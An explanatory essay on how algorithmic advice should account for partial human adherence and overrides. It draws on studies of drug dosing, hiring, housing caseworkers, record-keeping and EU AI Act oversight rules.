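The paper's main example has two steps, restated here as a choice between drugs with the numbers rescaled. A doctor usually prescribes an old drug, which gives a result worth 100 points. A new drug gives 110 points if the doctor changes the dose after a week. But the doctor has little experience with the new drug and would normally leave the dose alone, which harms the patient and gives −90 points. The best plan is to prescribe the new drug and then change the dose, so a standard algorithm recommends both steps.

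Suppose the doctor follows each piece of advice half the time. Half the patients get the old drug (100 points), a quarter get the new drug and the right dose (110), and a quarter get the new drug and the wrong dose (−90). The average is 55, compared with 100 if the doctor had never seen the advice.

| Adherence | Average result when the algorithm recommends the new drug |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 20% | 70 |
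| 50% | 55 |
| 80% | 76 |
| 95% | 100 |
| 100% | 110 |

Recommending the new drug is worthwhile only if the doctor follows more than 95% of the advice. Below that, the algorithm should recommend the old drug, even though it is not the best treatment.

Partial adherence can also help. If leaving the dose alone turned out to be worth 310 points, a doctor who followed half the advice would average 155, more than either the doctor's usual practice or the algorithm's plan would yield by itself. But a designer who knew this would recommend leaving the dose alone.

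The problem disappears when decisions don't affect each other. If a doctor makes one decision for each of a series of unrelated patients, ignoring advice only loses the benefit it would have brought, so the best decision is also the best advice. Under this model, a designer could ignore partial adherence for most bail hearings, but not for a long course of treatment.

When advice is designed as if people will always follow it, the benefit lost depends partly on what they do when they reject it. In a simulation of drug dosing, such advice lost up to 6.5% of the achievable benefit if doctors who rejected it always gave a low dose, but almost nothing if they always gave a high one. In a simulation of machine repairs, the loss reached 13%.

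To use the model, a designer needs to know the adherence level and people's usual practice in every situation, including rare ones. Records may contain few examples of what a doctor does after prescribing an unfamiliar drug. The adherence level is easier to establish, because the designer only needs a figure that it is unlikely to fall below. Designing for that figure gives the best guaranteed result. But the designer can't estimate adherence from cases where the advice matches usual practice, because the doctor would have done the same thing without the advice.

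Alibaba has tried a simpler version of this idea. Its researchers identified orders for which warehouse workers were more likely than not to reject the recommended box, and changed the recommendation for those orders. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that this reduced departures by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

### Advice for the cases people find hard

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's basic model assumes that every recommendation is equally likely to be followed, but people may ignore advice mainly when they feel sure of the answer. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, describe a way to design advice that accounts for such choices.

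They consider what a manager would do with the same job applicant if the algorithm recommended hiring, recommended rejection, or gave no recommendation. They assume that a recommendation never pushes the manager in the opposite direction, so for each applicant, the manager either follows whatever the algorithm recommends or ignores it.

A recommendation to hire therefore changes the outcome only if the manager would otherwise have rejected the applicant and is willing to comply. The designer should ask whether those applicants in particular are worth hiring, because the answer can differ from the answer for most applicants of that type.

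McLaughlin and Spiess tested this with 1,083 online participants, who each decided whether to hire 25 fictional applicants. Participants saw the job each applicant wanted (engineering, sales or communications), while the algorithm saw only the applicant's personality type, which was one of five. All the engineers were good, so participants needed no help with them. 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants were good. A perfectly rational person who knew either the job or the personality type, but not both, would get 76% of decisions right.

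One algorithm, called "predictive", recommended hiring applicants of a personality type whenever most of them were good. Another, called "complementary", used the same rule but counted only applicants who were not engineers. Their recommendations differed only for type E. Three of the five type E applicants were good, but two of those three were engineers, so the predictive algorithm recommended hiring type E applicants and the complementary algorithm recommended rejecting them.

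The first two columns of figures below follow from the mix of applicants, and the last two are the experiment's results.

| Algorithm | Correct if people always follow it | Correct if people hire every engineer and otherwise follow it | Actually correct | Recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 76% | 84% | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | 72% | 88% | 81.6% | 25.6% |

Participants without advice were right 69.5% of the time. The complementary algorithm was less accurate on its own than the other algorithm, but it was more useful as an adviser because people generally knew to ignore it for engineers.

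Two other algorithms gave no recommendation for some personality types, and participants who used them were right 78.8% and 80.1% of the time. The second could in theory have helped a rational person get 24 of the 25 decisions right, but it did no better than the simpler complementary algorithm, perhaps because people found it harder to use.

The complementary design is risky if people trust the algorithm too much, because someone who always followed it would reject good engineers and do worse than with the predictive algorithm. Users need to understand which cases the advice is for, but 376 of the 961 participants who received advice failed at least one question about how their algorithm worked. The results for those participants were too noisy to show a clear benefit. The researchers also knew exactly what the participants knew, which a real employer would not.

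McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two ways to design advice without that knowledge. One is to learn from the mistakes people make without advice. Suppose managers reject 40 of every 100 applicants of a certain kind, and 25 of those 40 would have been good. If missing a good applicant is as bad as hiring a bad one, the algorithm should recommend hiring this kind of applicant. This helps on average as long as managers are at least as likely to follow the advice when their own decision would be wrong as when it would be right. If only 15 of the 40 would have been good, the algorithm should not recommend hiring. The method requires records of unassisted decisions and of how every applicant would have turned out, so selective labels are a serious obstacle.

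The other way is to try several sets of recommendations at random and keep the one that led to the best outcomes for each kind of case. The designer then doesn't have to guess who will comply. But the method assumes that people respond to a recommendation the same way whichever set it belongs to, and they may not. For example, a manager who notices that an algorithm recommends almost everyone may stop paying attention to it.

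A designer can also tailor advice to the individual user. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) describes a system that estimates how likely a user is to accept advice that contradicts them, based partly on how confident they are. If the chance is below 50%, the system withholds the advice, since considering it would take the user time and effort. The system performed well, but was tested only with simulated users. With real users, it might withhold advice just when someone is confident and wrong.

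### A limited budget of overrides

Organizations can also limit how often people depart from a recommendation. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who allocates housing and has a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed period. The default rule gives each place to the neediest household, but the caseworker can use an override to give it to the household that would benefit most, which may not be the neediest.

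The caseworker should use an override only if the gain is at least as large as the expected gain from saving it for later. Suppose one override and two decisions remain. For each decision, there is a 50% chance that an override gains 10 points and a 50% chance that it gains nothing because the default is the best choice. Saving the override for the last decision is worth 5 points on average, so the caseworker should use it on the first decision if it would gain 10 points there.

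Now suppose an override gains nothing half the time, 2 points 40% of the time and 50 points 10% of the time. Saving it is worth 5.8 points on average, so the caseworker should pass up a gain of 2 and wait. The chance of using the override on the first decision falls from 50% to 10%, although the average gain is similar. Multiplying every gain by ten would change neither percentage. Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that how often the ideal caseworker overrides depends on whether the gains are fairly even or come mostly from a few exceptional cases, not on their overall size.

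Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. The caseworkers had no algorithm to override and no override budget. The researchers trained a simple decision tree to predict placements from 34 facts about each household, treated its predictions as the default, and counted every other placement as an override. These "overrides" are therefore departures from the caseworkers' own usual practice, and some may be cases that the tree predicted badly.

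Caseworkers' overrides varied with the available space. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers sent a household to a shelter against the prediction were 19% lower. When about six more than usual had left the shelters, those odds were 16% higher. The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and higher in October, when the federal budget year starts, than in November or December.

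Anyone working with scarce housing might behave like this, whether or not they have a budget. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that Monday's cases may be unusual because they include households who waited over the weekend. The study does not show whether giving caseworkers a real budget would improve their decisions.

### How the rules change the override rate

An override rate means different things under different rules. Suppose a caseworker disagrees with 30 out of 100 recommendations:

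| Rule | Overrides in this example | What the rate mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | 30 | How often the caseworker disagrees |
| Override with written reasons | 18 | How often the caseworker disagrees strongly enough to do the paperwork |
| No more than 10 overrides | 10 | The limit |

Even when people are free to override advice, the override rate can understate disagreement if they fear blame for departing from it. Suppose overrides fall from 30 to 18 after an agency starts asking for reasons. The 12 missing overrides may include good ones that seemed too much trouble to explain, so the fall does not show that staff have come to agree with the algorithm.

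Written reasons give researchers something to check. If a caseworker writes that the algorithm used an old address, an auditor can look up the address. A reason like "flight risk", which was enough in Kentucky, gives the auditor much less to check. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) lists written reasons and supervisor approval among the measures that agencies already use and researchers still need to evaluate.

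Under a strict limit, the number of overrides is weak evidence of how much people disagree with the recommendations. Their choice of cases is more informative, because they should save their overrides for the cases they care about most. Their standard for overriding will also change over time. In Pokharel and colleagues' model, a caseworker with unused overrides near the end of the year should use them for smaller gains, so a household might get a place in December that an identical household missed in March. A limit also restricts skilled and unskilled decision-makers equally, and people may find ways around it, as some of Virginia's pretrial officers did.

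### What to record

To interpret departures later, an organization needs at least five records for each case:

- The person's first judgement, at least in a random sample of cases. Without it, nobody can tell influence from agreement.
- The advice that the person actually saw, including any score or warning, the version of the algorithm, and any changes that staff made beforehand. Cases in which the algorithm gave no advice belong in the log too.
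- The final decision, in enough detail to show partial departures. A log that records only "released" or "not released" would miss the supervised release that New York's judges often ordered.
- The reason for any departure, which can help to separate private information from a different goal or a simple dislike of the tool.
- The outcome, such as whether the person came to court. The log should mark outcomes that nobody could observe as missing, and not as good or bad.

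Wolczynski and colleagues' system requires a measure of the user's confidence in each first judgement. Green recommends that agencies track overrides to check for racial disparities, and that they keep monitoring a tool after introducing it, because the way people use it can change.

A manager with only two of these records, the advice and the decision, can still calculate an adherence rate and may be tempted to set a target for it. Suppose staff handle 1,000 cases and override the algorithm in 200, for an adherence rate of 80%. They are right in 120 of the overrides and wrong in the other 80. If management demands 90% adherence, staff must give up 100 overrides. Any 100 will meet the target, but the effect on mistakes depends on which ones they give up. If they choose at random, they lose on average 60 good overrides and 40 bad ones, and make 20 more mistakes than before. If they can tell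 which overrides are doubtful and give up all 80 bad ones and 20 good ones, they make 60 fewer mistakes.

Staff who are given a target for reducing overrides may well give up the wrong ones. The easiest to drop are those that take the most work to justify, and these could be the ones based on facts missing from the file. Staff could also reach the target without changing any decisions, by adjusting the answers they enter into the algorithm until it recommends what they wanted.

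In McLaughlin and Spiess's experiment, participants made more mistakes with the predictive algorithm but rejected fewer of its recommendations, so a manager who judged the algorithms by adherence would have preferred it. In the drug example, raising adherence from 20% to 50% would have lowered the average result from 70 points to 55.

A reasonable argument for encouraging adherence comes from Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, who prove that higher adherence never makes the best achievable result worse, provided the designer adjusts the advice to the level of adherence. But their proof assumes that the designer's model is correct, so it doesn't cover a doctor who overrides the advice because of information the algorithm lacks.

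### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require some of these systems to allow for departures. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and the courts. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables its overseers to understand what it can and cannot do, to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names, and to disregard, override or reverse the output.

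These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed them. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), they will apply to standalone systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI that is part of a product, such as a medical device, from August 2, 2028.

Awareness of automation bias may not do much to prevent it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2025, criticizes the Act for focusing on the companies that provide AI systems and neglecting how design and context cause the bias. For example, a provider might clearly warn against over-reliance, while the hospital that buys the system gives its doctors two minutes per scan.

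### Does required oversight work?

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches rely on people to recognize when an algorithm is wrong, which they generally do badly. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

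Green also objects that oversight can make a bad algorithm look acceptable and shift blame to the people using it. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies that supplied the system were more responsible than the detectives, because they had chosen to use it.

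Green also points to a contradiction in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling on COMPAS. The court allowed a judge to consider the score partly because the sentence would have been the same without it. But a score that never changes a sentence is useless, because it can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

Some official guidance says that regulators should treat an algorithm's decisions as fully automated if people agree with it too often. This could encourage agencies to aim for a minimum number of overrides. Staff could meet that minimum by overriding good recommendations, just as they could meet an adherence target by following bad ones.

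Green would still have people oversee algorithms, but he wants agencies to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it effectively. Agencies would test this in the laboratory, first with lay people and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. None of the policies he examined required agencies to test how people and an algorithm work together before using it.

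The case for keeping human oversight is stronger where people have information that the algorithm lacks. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. People affected by a decision may also want someone to hear an explanation that the software has no field for, even if this does not improve accuracy on average.

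Some kinds of override can also be useful even when overrides do harm on average. Suppose overseers reverse 100 decisions and are wrong in 60 of them. Banning overrides would prevent a net 20 mistakes. But if, according to the written reasons, 30 of the 40 good overrides were made to correct data errors and few of the bad ones were, the agency could do better by allowing overrides for data errors and restricting the rest.
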